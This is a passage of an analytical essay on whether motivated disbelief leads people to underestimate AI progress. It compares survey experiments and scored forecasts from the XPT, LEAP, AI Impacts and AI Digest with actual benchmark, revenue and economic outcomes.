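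Participants first answered a standard questionnaire about their attitudes to AI. Some then saw the offices labelled as two municipalities, while others read that specialised clerks had handled the applications in one row and AI in the other. The researchers swapped the numbers for half of each group, so AI did better in some versions and the clerks did better in others.

In an experiment with 1,692 participants, attitudes made no difference to how people read a table about municipalities. When the labels mentioned AI, people whose attitudes strongly favoured the correct answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose it than those who saw neutral labels, and people whose attitudes went strongly against it were more than 20 points less likely. In a second experiment, with 2,464 participants, the researchers found a similar pattern for the safety of self-driving cars. For predictions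 of whether prisoners would reoffend, unwelcome results made people less accurate, but welcome ones did not make them more accurate.

A separate question about whether the government should regulate AI more strictly had little effect, except for the prisoners, where it lowered accuracy by up to 15 points. This gives little support to the idea that solution aversion shapes how people judge AI's abilities, although the researchers asked about performance, not danger.

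These experiments are stronger evidence than Meikle's that attitudes affect how people read evidence about AI. They were large and preregistered, and the correct answer didn't depend on anyone's view of the future. But the researchers could not randomly assign attitudes, and the attitudes they measured were partly beliefs, since their questionnaire covered concerns that AI makes errors as well as feelings, such as finding it sinister. Someone who has seen AI make errors might skim the numbers and wrongly guess that the clerks did better, even without wanting that to be true.

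Many participants do seem to have been guessing. Only 52% chose the correct answer about parking permits, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The two-answer format also leaves room for the biased guessing that Windschitl, Smith and colleagues described. Hemesath and Tepe themselves point out that people may treat such a table as a claim from a source they don't fully trust, and give it less weight when it contradicts what they already think, much as Eva did with the company's report.

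The errors went in both directions, since people who liked AI misread the tables in which humans did better. If attitudes affect forecasts in the same way, whether the public underestimates AI on average would depend on how many people like AI and how strongly they feel about it.

### Other people's jobs and one's own

People seem more willing to believe that AI will take jobs than that it will take their own. Meikle cites a 2018 Gallup poll in which about three-quarters of Americans were optimistic about AI's effect on their own lives. Nearly as many expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created, but most did not expect to lose their own. He treats this as evidence of motivated reasoning.

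The answers are compatible, however. Suppose that AI eliminates 20% of jobs over ten years. Everyone who predicted job losses would be right, and so would the 80% of workers who said their own jobs were safe. To find an error, a pollster would have to ask for numbers. If workers on average expected 20% of all jobs to go but put their own risk at 5%, the two averages could not both be right.

Even if people rate their own jobs as harder to automate than other jobs, the cause might not be wishful thinking. A bookkeeper knows that some clients bring in receipts in a shoebox and others have to be talked out of illegal deductions, but may know little about a paralegal's work except that it involves documents. Jobs look easier to automate to people who know less about them. The same difference in knowledge may explain why people rated their own risk of catching COVID-19 below that of their peers.

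Workers' survey answers don't suggest that those with the most to lose from automation are the most likely to dismiss the threat. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (Armstrong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed an Amazon-sponsored survey of more than 9,000 workers in nine countries. More workers expected new technology to help than to harm their safety, pay and autonomy. Workers were most positive about automation's effect on their wages and job security in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, which have strong safety nets. They were neutral or negative in Australia, Britain and the United States, where losing a job costs people more.

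Motivated disbelief would instead predict more denial where the threat is greater. But countries differ in many other ways, and strong labour protections may mean that automation actually threatens European workers less. The researchers also asked only whether the effects would be good or bad, not how soon machines could do the work. In a survey experiment, workers who read that they would get a bonus if a new technology raised their productivity viewed it more favourably. That is hardly a bias, since the bonus made the technology better for them.

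A more direct approach is to compare workers' estimates with an outside figure. *Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) describes two such experiments. Lergetporer and colleagues (2023) found that workers underestimated how much of their own occupation machines could do, and that they changed their training plans when they learned the experts' estimate. Golin and Rauh (2022) found that information about automation made people more supportive of redistribution but had only a limited effect on their intentions to retrain.

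People changed their plans, which suggests that many had not known the figure. Motive may still have played a part, because a clear number also leaves less room for wishful thinking. The result does show that workers can revise their disbelief about their own occupation. AI researchers, who know more than most workers about what the machines can do, have made similar forecasts about their own occupation.

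### Employers who stood to gain

Employers offer a useful check on motivated disbelief, because automation may threaten a worker's salary but raise the employer's profits. Between November 2024 and April 2025, Brüll and colleagues surveyed German tax advisors, who often run firms with clerks and assistants, by emailing more than 80,000 addresses from the official register. Respondents estimated the share of core activities in four occupations that machines could already do.

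The researchers then showed randomly chosen respondents how their estimates compared with those of the Job-Futuromat, a tool from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency. It calculates the share of an occupation's core tasks that a machine could do, which was 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified tax assistants, 62% for tax advisors and 57% for auditors.

Respondents' own estimates were clearly lower than the expert figures, and they raised them after seeing those figures, especially for clerks and assistants. They also expected their revenue and profits to grow faster, because German law largely fixes tax advisors' fees and clerks who work faster can serve more clients. They expected wages to grow hardly any faster and did not change their plans for hiring or firing. Records of their job advertisements also showed no change.

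Wishful thinking is a poor explanation for the low estimates for clerks. An employer who expects automation to raise profits has a reason to overestimate it, but these employers underestimated it. They probably either didn't know how much of the work software could already handle or meant something different by "automated".

Tax advisors may also have been right to doubt the Job-Futuromat's scores. It counts every core task equally, so an occupation in which a machine can do eight of ten tasks scores 80%, even if the other two take up most of the week. It measures what is technically possible, not what firms do. Tax clerks score 100%, yet German firms still employ them and have struggled for years to find enough. A tax advisor who put the figure at 60% may have been thinking of what happens in practice.

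One finding does fit motivated disbelief. The respondents, mostly tax advisors themselves, adjusted their estimates less for tax advisors than for their staff. But they also adjusted them less for auditors, a job most of them did not hold. Brüll and colleagues think firms see more reluctance to automate at the top of the profession. Respondents may also have identified with auditors as fellow professionals, or thought that judgment matters more in both jobs than a list of tasks suggests.

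## Scored forecasts of AI capabilities

People can disagree about how much of a clerk's job a machine could do because they may mean different things by it. Forecasts of test scores are easier to judge, since an AI system either reaches a given score by a given date or doesn't. Researchers have collected such forecasts since 2021. The forecasts with the largest errors were nearly all too low, though one group's forecasts were close to the actual scores.

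### The 2022 tournament

In mid-2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were superforecasters, and others were experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease. They answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known outcomes, and the institute scored the forecasts on those questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

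Four of the outcomes concerned AI. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute's summary of the results, lists the probability each group gave to what happened.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
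| Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school mathematicians, was the biggest surprise. The two groups' Brier scores on that question were:

Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955

Domain experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835

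The worst possible score is 1. If the true chance had been 2.3%, the superforecasters' expected score would have been about 0.02.

The two scores look similar, even though the experts thought a gold medal nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters did, because squared error varies little among small probabilities. A logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates the groups more clearly. It is 3.8 for the superforecasters and 2.5 for the experts, and lower is again better.

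The Olympiad result alone could have been bad luck, since events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times. Four surprises are harder to explain as luck. If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have put the chance of all four at about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' at about 1 in 500. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so the forecasters may have made one large mistake that affected all four answers.

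*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, an early account of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), reports that participants agreed much more about what AI would do in the near future than about its long-term risks. Despite this agreement, the near-term forecasts were unreliable.

An earlier set of forecasts had gone wrong in the same way. Between 2021 and 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt compared forecasts with results on benchmarks including MATH. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters on the prediction platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the crowd on Metaculus did best. In the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low. The superforecasters had already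 seen how far off they were, so a lack of feedback doesn't explain their second error.

### Hydrogen and carbon capture

Participants in the 2022 tournament also overestimated progress in some technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 320,000 tonnes from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts.

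Normalcy bias can't explain these errors, because people who expect things to go on as usual would have expected hydrogen to stay expensive. Desirability bias could, if the forecasters hoped for cheap clean energy and dreaded powerful AI, but the scores don't record what the forecasters wanted. Alternatively, the forecasters may have trusted the targets that governments and companies had announced for hydrogen and carbon capture, whereas nobody had announced a target date for a high MMLU score.

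The experts on AI and on climate technology both expected more change than the superforecasters did, which made the AI experts more accurate and the climate experts less accurate. So the AI experts may have been more accurate partly because people expect a lot from the field they work in, not only because they knew more.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average accuracy would have placed them around the 3rd percentile of participants. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't beat the trend rule either.

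Those rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. But someone who assumed no change would have been badly wrong about the MATH benchmark, and an Olympiad medal has no obvious trend to extrapolate.

The institute also found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy and their views on long-term risks, including the risk from AI. If dread of AI had lowered forecasts a lot, the most worried people might have scored worse. This is a weak test, though, because the accuracy scores included questions about nuclear weapons and hydrogen, where dread of AI should have made no difference.

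### A panel that forecasts every month

In June 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which surveys the same people every month. Its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

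For most quantities, panel members give a median and two other percentiles. Someone who gives 9% as the 25th percentile, for example, thinks there is a 75% chance the result will be above 9%. They also write their reasons. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

Forecasts differed little between types of expert, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. If wishes strongly affected forecasts, staff at AI companies, who benefit from rapid progress, should have expected faster progress than the economists did. Compared with the experts, the general public expected slower progress and superforecasters expected slightly slower progress.

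Results soon overtook several of the forecasts. Many of the comparisons come from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, scored his own forecasts along with other people's.

| Question | Median expert | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath by 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 | 14% | At least 33% soon after the survey closed |
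| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2030 | 33% | At least 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest software task completed with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |

FrontierMath consists of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. The median member of the public expected AI to score 50% by 2030, and Todd expected 32% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025. LiveCodeBench Pro tests AI on difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33% on one set of these problems, the score that the median expert expected in 2030. Todd gives a figure of 53% for the end of 2025. The two figures may differ because the benchmark's problems change over time, but both were far above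 the 14% expected for 2026.

These comparisons make experts look worse than a complete record would. A forecast for 2030 can prove too low in 2026, as soon as AI passes it, but nobody can prove it too high until 2030. Anyone who scores long-range forecasts early will therefore find mostly underestimates. The forecasts for 2026 suffer less from this problem because little time remains before they can be proved too high.

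Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, by 2030, so reluctance to believe in rapid progress is unlikely to explain his errors. He attributes them mainly to doubt about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, which led him to place many of his forecasts halfway between the older, slower trend and the newer one. He also overlooked that on a steady logarithmic trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, a mistake that resembles exponential growth bias.

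### Forecasts of longer tasks

Some of the panel's forecasts can be checked against one another. METR, a group that tests AI systems, measures the longest software task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, where a task's length is the time a human expert needs to do it. In April and May 2026, the institute asked panel members how long a task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, and in what year that length would reach eight hours. It published the answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

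The length was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of December, which means doubling about every seven months. At that pace, it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert expected that to happen in 2030.

Someone who assumed a constant gain in hours each month, instead of doubling, would expect eight hours in about September 2028. Superforecasters' median answers, 3.5 hours at the end of 2026 and eight hours in 2028, fit that straight line well. The experts' answers imply that the monthly gain would shrink. The public's answers, three hours at the end of 2026 and eight hours in 2037, imply a much sharper slowdown.

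Levy and Tasoff's formula describes people who predict the next period well and underestimate later ones, and the superforecasters' answers fit this pattern. But the same answers could come from people who expect the doubling to stop. The medians for two questions may also come from different people, so it is possible that no one held both views.

Before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was close to the median expert's forecast for a date nearly eight months later. Todd had predicted about six hours by the end of 2026, and in October he thought that was on track.

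### Forecasting what the panel will say

Other questions about AI cannot be settled by a score. In its first survey, the panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the slow version, AI could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher, though more slowly than most people. The institute asked the panelists what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each description as the best match for what had happened.

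On average, experts answered 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress. Murphy and colleagues first presented these figures as the probabilities of slow and rapid progress, but they are forecasts of a panel's vote shares. Suppose Gita is certain that in 2030, 60% of the panel will choose "slow" and 40% "moderate". Hugo thinks there is a 60% chance that everyone will choose "slow" and a 40% chance that everyone will choose "moderate". Both expect "slow" to get 60% of the votes on average, but Gita is certain it will win, while Hugo thinks it has a 40% chance of losing.

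The blogger titotal explained the problem in detail, and the institute corrected its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. According to the corrected report, the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will choose rapid progress.

Critics also objected that the slow scenario included so much progress that people who expected very little had no suitable option. One of the report's researchers replied that the question asked for the best match, so those people could still choose "slow". He added that some panel members thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. People who disagree that much about the present can give different forecasts even if they agree about the speed of change.

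The institute used this format because it settles a vague question on a known date, which lets it reward people for accuracy. But the format is poorly suited to detecting motivated disbelief. If panel members were reluctant to admit in 2030 how far AI had come, their earlier forecasts that the panel would judge progress to be modest would count as accurate.

The same weakness affects the panel's forecast of AGI. Members estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed. The definition required an AI system to do better than nine out of ten professionals at 90% or more of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Members gave a probability directly, which avoided the confusion between shares and probabilities. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave 80%. If the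 panel did come to agree, the median expert expected this by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

### How far the panel revised

Many panel members changed their minds between summer 2025 and spring 2026, but most of the changes were small. The institute twice asked them to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture.

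| Group | Average level expected in 2025 | Average level expected in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%.

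Superforecasters revised their forecasts the most. In 2025 they expected slightly less progress than experts did, and by the spring of 2026 they expected AGI and AI that could complete eight-hour tasks sooner. People protecting a belief would be unlikely to revise it this readily, although the superforecasters' forecasts in Steinhardt's comparison were too low for a second year.

The public's estimate barely changed, which could mean that people resisted the news or never heard it. Small changes can also be reasonable, since someone may be surprised by a mathematics score and still doubt that it is strong evidence about society in 2040.

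The panel's opinions of AI also give mixed evidence on whether wishes distorted the forecasts. In 2026, 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public. The public was the least positive about AI and expected the slowest progress, which fits motivated disbelief. But the superforecasters were the most positive, and they initially expected less progress than the experts did. People who understand more about AI may both like it more and expect more of it, without one opinion causing the other.

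### AI researchers' forecasts

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers about the future since 2016. The first survey appeared in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which pointed out that many of the forecasts were for the following decade and could therefore be used to judge the researchers' reliability. For example, the researchers expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026, and chatbots could do so by 2023.

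In *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts repeated the survey with 2,778 researchers and nearly identical questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the researchers' combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task, without help, better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. In the survey a year earlier, the date was 2060.

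Other researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Their 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. Machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, and neither question was about when employers would actually use the machines, so the gap comes largely from the wording. It is much larger than most disagreements among AI forecasters.

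Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people think of their own livelihood, and they resist the thought. It may also make them think of the hardest job they can imagine, or of jobs where customers prefer a human. The survey doesn't separate these explanations.

Researchers also predicted that AI research would be automated later than truck driving, retail sales or surgery. They may overrate their own work, as people often do. They also know what is difficult about it, and may know little about surgery. They may also think AI research must be automated late, because machines that could do it might soon learn to do everything else.

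The dates also depend on how analysts combine the answers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each researcher gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and that an analyst must fit a curve to each set and then merge the curves. Suppose three researchers put the chance of some event by 2040 at 10%, 20% and 90%. The average is 40% but the median is 20%, so an analyst who uses the median will report a later date.

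The researchers' largest known error concerns mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Todd reports that their median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. The survey's example was the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000, of which mathematicians had solved one. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved another, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

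The researchers' median date of 2054 still left some chance of an earlier solution. If the chance is the same every year and reaches 50% after 30 years, it is about 2.3% a year, or 4.5% over the first two years. LEAP's experts were more optimistic. In 2025 they gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040, which is about 6% a year. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. All of them would have considered a solution in 2026 unlikely, but the first group much more so.

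Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted it. He made the forecast in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

### Forecasters who came close

The best evidence against a general tendency to underestimate AI comes from a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. From 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, it asked readers to forecast how AI would do by the end of 2025, and 421 people took part, according to *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025). The research group Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results on five benchmarks.

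| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

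Epoch AI judged four of the five forecasts to be about right or fairly close, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, which was 7 points too high. The Cybench forecast was 20 points too low. OSWorld's result was 66.3% when Epoch AI wrote its analysis, but it was later corrected to 72.6%, which makes that forecast less accurate. Still, the median forecaster expected a large improvement within a year on all five benchmarks.

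The participants also judged their own uncertainty well. The ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result contained it between 70% and 87% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The British experts who forecast the COVID-19 pandemic did much worse. But only about a third of AI Digest's forecasters gave a usable range, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

Most of these people were worried about AI. Three-quarters of them thought there was more than a 10% chance that AI able to outdo human workers at every task would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. If fear generally caused disbelief, we would expect them to have badly underestimated progress. But they weren't a random sample. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and people who refuse to think about AI are unlikely to see either. Some may even have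 wanted fast progress to prove their warnings right.

Participants' long-term expectations made little difference to their accuracy. The half who expected AI to outdo workers at every task by 2030 predicted the 2025 benchmark results slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant.

News had a larger effect on the forecasts. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored about 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards. The announcement did not change what people wanted from AI, so the new information must have caused most of the jump.

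The same forecasters did less well on dangerous capabilities. Their median probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for its models during 2025 was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for helping people make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is (0.16 + 0.12 + 0.49) / 3 = 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, though three questions are too few to prove much. Almost two-thirds of the error comes from the question about weapons.

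Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the survey, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her benchmark forecasts had been somewhat too high and her forecast of AI companies' revenue much too low.

The heads of AI companies, who expected the most, were also wrong, though by less. Todd found that they were mostly a little too optimistic, and that someone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well. Their money and reputations depended on rapid progress, so their error fits desirability bias, although it could also be salesmanship.

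But *AI 2027* made a similar error. The 2025 scenario, written as a warning, described AI improving so fast that it might end in catastrophe. Todd, citing Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), says that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. The comparison overstates the writers' error, because the scenario described what they thought most likely and their median forecast was slower. Fear of AI does not seem to have lowered their forecast, and if anything it may have raised it.

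## Forecasts of AI's effects on the economy and society

An AI system could pass every law exam in the United States without putting any lawyers out of work. People who underestimated AI's test scores may therefore have been right about its effect on jobs, or may even have overestimated it. Wishes should also influence forecasts of AI's effects more than forecasts of its test scores, because most people care far more about their income than about a benchmark.

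### What people expect if progress is rapid

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the experts they contacted completed it, so those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

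Participants forecast the American economy as they expected it to develop, then again assuming that AI progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI does better work than any freelance programmer, paralegal or customer service agent, and robots can help in any home or factory, all as cheaply and reliably as people. The researchers explained that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation or social norms might delay its use. On average, economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate 47% and rapid 14%. The other groups gave similar answers.

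The table shows the median forecasts for 2050. Growth is the yearly average for 2045 to 2049, and participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| Group | Growth, overall | Growth, if rapid | Participation, overall | Participation, if rapid | Wealth held by richest 10%, overall | Wealth held by richest 10%, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
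| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

For comparison, growth averaged 2.4% in the five years to 2025, participation was 62.6% in January 2025, and the richest 10% of households held 71.2% of wealth in 2023.

The economists' forecasts for rapid progress all have precedents. The American economy grew by about 4.1% a year from 1951 to 1973, labor force participation was about as low before large numbers of women took paid jobs, and wealth was about as concentrated in the late 1930s. Some writers on AI have discussed growth of around 30% a year, but no group's median forecast came close to that. If progress was rapid, the economists expected unemployment of only 6% in 2050, and the AI experts expected 8%. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested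 in 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years.

These forecasts still imply large changes. An economy that grows by 3.5% a year doubles in 20 years, compared with 28 years at 2.5%. Economists expected labour force participation in 2050 to be 4.2 percentage points lower after rapid AI progress than after slow progress, a difference of roughly 10 million people according to Karger and colleagues. Even the economists' overall forecast of 2.5% growth for the late 2020s was higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts the researchers compared it with.

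Medians also don't show how unsure people were. The median economist saw a one in ten chance that, under rapid progress, growth in the late 2040s would be above 7%, and the same chance that it would be below 1%. The economists' combined forecasts for rapid progress gave about a one in seven chance that fewer than 45% of adults would be in the labour force by 2050.

### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about economics

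Economists' growth forecasts may differ because they disagree about how fast AI will improve or about how that improvement would affect the economy. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that most of the disagreement is about AI progress, while Karger and colleagues concluded that it is mostly about the economic effects.

Suppose Ida and Jan both expect growth of 2.4% without rapid AI progress and 3.4% with it. Ida gives rapid progress a 10% chance and Jan gives it 20%, so their overall forecasts are 2.5% and 2.6%. Jan thinks rapid progress is twice as likely as Ida does, but forecasts almost the same growth. Kim also gives rapid progress a 10% chance, but expects growth of 3.0% without it and 4.5% with it. Kim's overall forecast is 3.15%, which is much further from Ida's than Jan's is.

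The researchers did a similar comparison for all the economists. They fitted a probability distribution to each person's forecasts, pooled the distributions, and split the total variance into four parts. For growth in 2030, the parts were:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
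| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from people's own uncertainty. Nearly all the disagreement is about what happens within a scenario. The same was true of participation in 2050, where disagreement within scenarios made up 39.7% of the variance and disagreement about the scenarios made up 0.2%.

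The calculation somewhat understates disagreement about AI because it merges slow and moderate progress into one scenario. A quarter of the economists gave slow progress a 17% chance or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. When one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, the calculation counts the difference in their growth forecasts as disagreement about economics. But the economists expected growth to differ by only about 0.6 percentage points between those two scenarios, so a rough correction would raise the share attributed to disagreement about AI from 0.3% to about 2%.

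A bigger problem is that disagreement about how likely rapid AI progress is can matter only if people think such progress would affect growth. Economists expected rapid progress to add about one point to growth by 2030. If Ida and Jan expected it to add ten points, their overall forecasts would be 3.4% and 4.4%, and their disagreement about AI would matter a great deal. So if economists underestimate the effects of rapid progress, the calculation also underestimates the importance of disagreement about how likely it is. The split accurately describes the economists' beliefs, but it can't show that those beliefs are sound.

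The small expected effect of rapid AI progress also explains why better news about AI barely changes economic forecasts. In February 2026, members of LEAP, a monthly forecasting panel, gave rapid progress a higher probability than Karger and colleagues' participants had, but their economic forecasts were much the same. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, raising its probability by ten percentage points adds only 0.1 percentage points to the growth forecast.

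Karger and colleagues mention another limit, which is that participants may have pictured different things when they read the same scenario, so some of the apparent disagreement about economics could be disagreement about AI. Participants' written answers suggest that most of those who departed from the scenario assumed faster progress on mental tasks and slower progress on robots than it described.

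### Forecasts that have come due

Few forecasts of AI's effects have known outcomes yet, and those that do were too low on some questions and too high on others. Most of the figures below come from Todd and from Epoch AI's analysis of the AI Digest survey, whose participants' forecasts were close on most benchmarks.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
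| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work assisted by AI at the end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| Share of Americans naming computers and technology as the country's most important problem in 2025 | 2% | About 0.6% |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by late 2026 | None expected by most forecasters | None so far |

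The survey gave participants an outdated revenue figure of $4.7 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times that figure. Applying the same multiple to the true figure, about $6.4 billion, would have given $22 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for about 40% of the error. The rest arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, while many participants assumed it would double or triple.

These people had expected faster progress than almost anyone else, so reluctance to believe in AI probably didn't cause their underestimates. Even *AI 2027* forecast that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion, according to Todd. Todd, who had underestimated several benchmark results, may have overestimated revenue, with a median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026.

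Economists may be underestimating how quickly people adopt AI at work. Their median forecast was that AI would assist 10.1% of working hours in 2030, up from an estimated 3.35% in 2024. If Todd's figure of 5.7% for the end of 2025 measures the same thing, a straight line through the 2024 and 2025 estimates would pass 10% by 2028.

Participants in the AI Digest survey overestimated how much the public would worry about AI. Most were worried themselves and may have assumed others soon would be too. A few expected 5% or more of Americans to name technology as the country's biggest problem, partly because they thought AI would take many jobs. That is a demanding measure of worry, because a person can worry a lot about AI and still name the cost of living.

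So far, forecasters who expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment have been right. AI revenue can be far above forecast without contradicting them, because $30.4 billion is only about 0.1% of the roughly $30 trillion the American economy produced in 2025.

AI may already have affected some groups of workers in ways that aggregate figures don't show. Karger and colleagues cite an American study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was not strongly linked to whether firms had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it.

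LEAP's experts do not expect young workers' prospects to improve much. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, people with at most a year of experience made up about 7% of hires at the 15 largest technology companies in 2025, down from 15% in 2019 and 2023. The median expert expected the share to be 7.8% in 2040, and the median superforecaster expected 10%. Some forecasters blamed AI, and others the wider economy.

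### Why more code has not meant as much more software

Software is a good place to study the gap between what AI can do and what it changes, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who started using an AI tool with similarly active developers in the same week a year earlier.

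The study covered three generations of tools: programs that complete a line as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete a task alone. The table shows how much each kind of output increased among developers who used all three.

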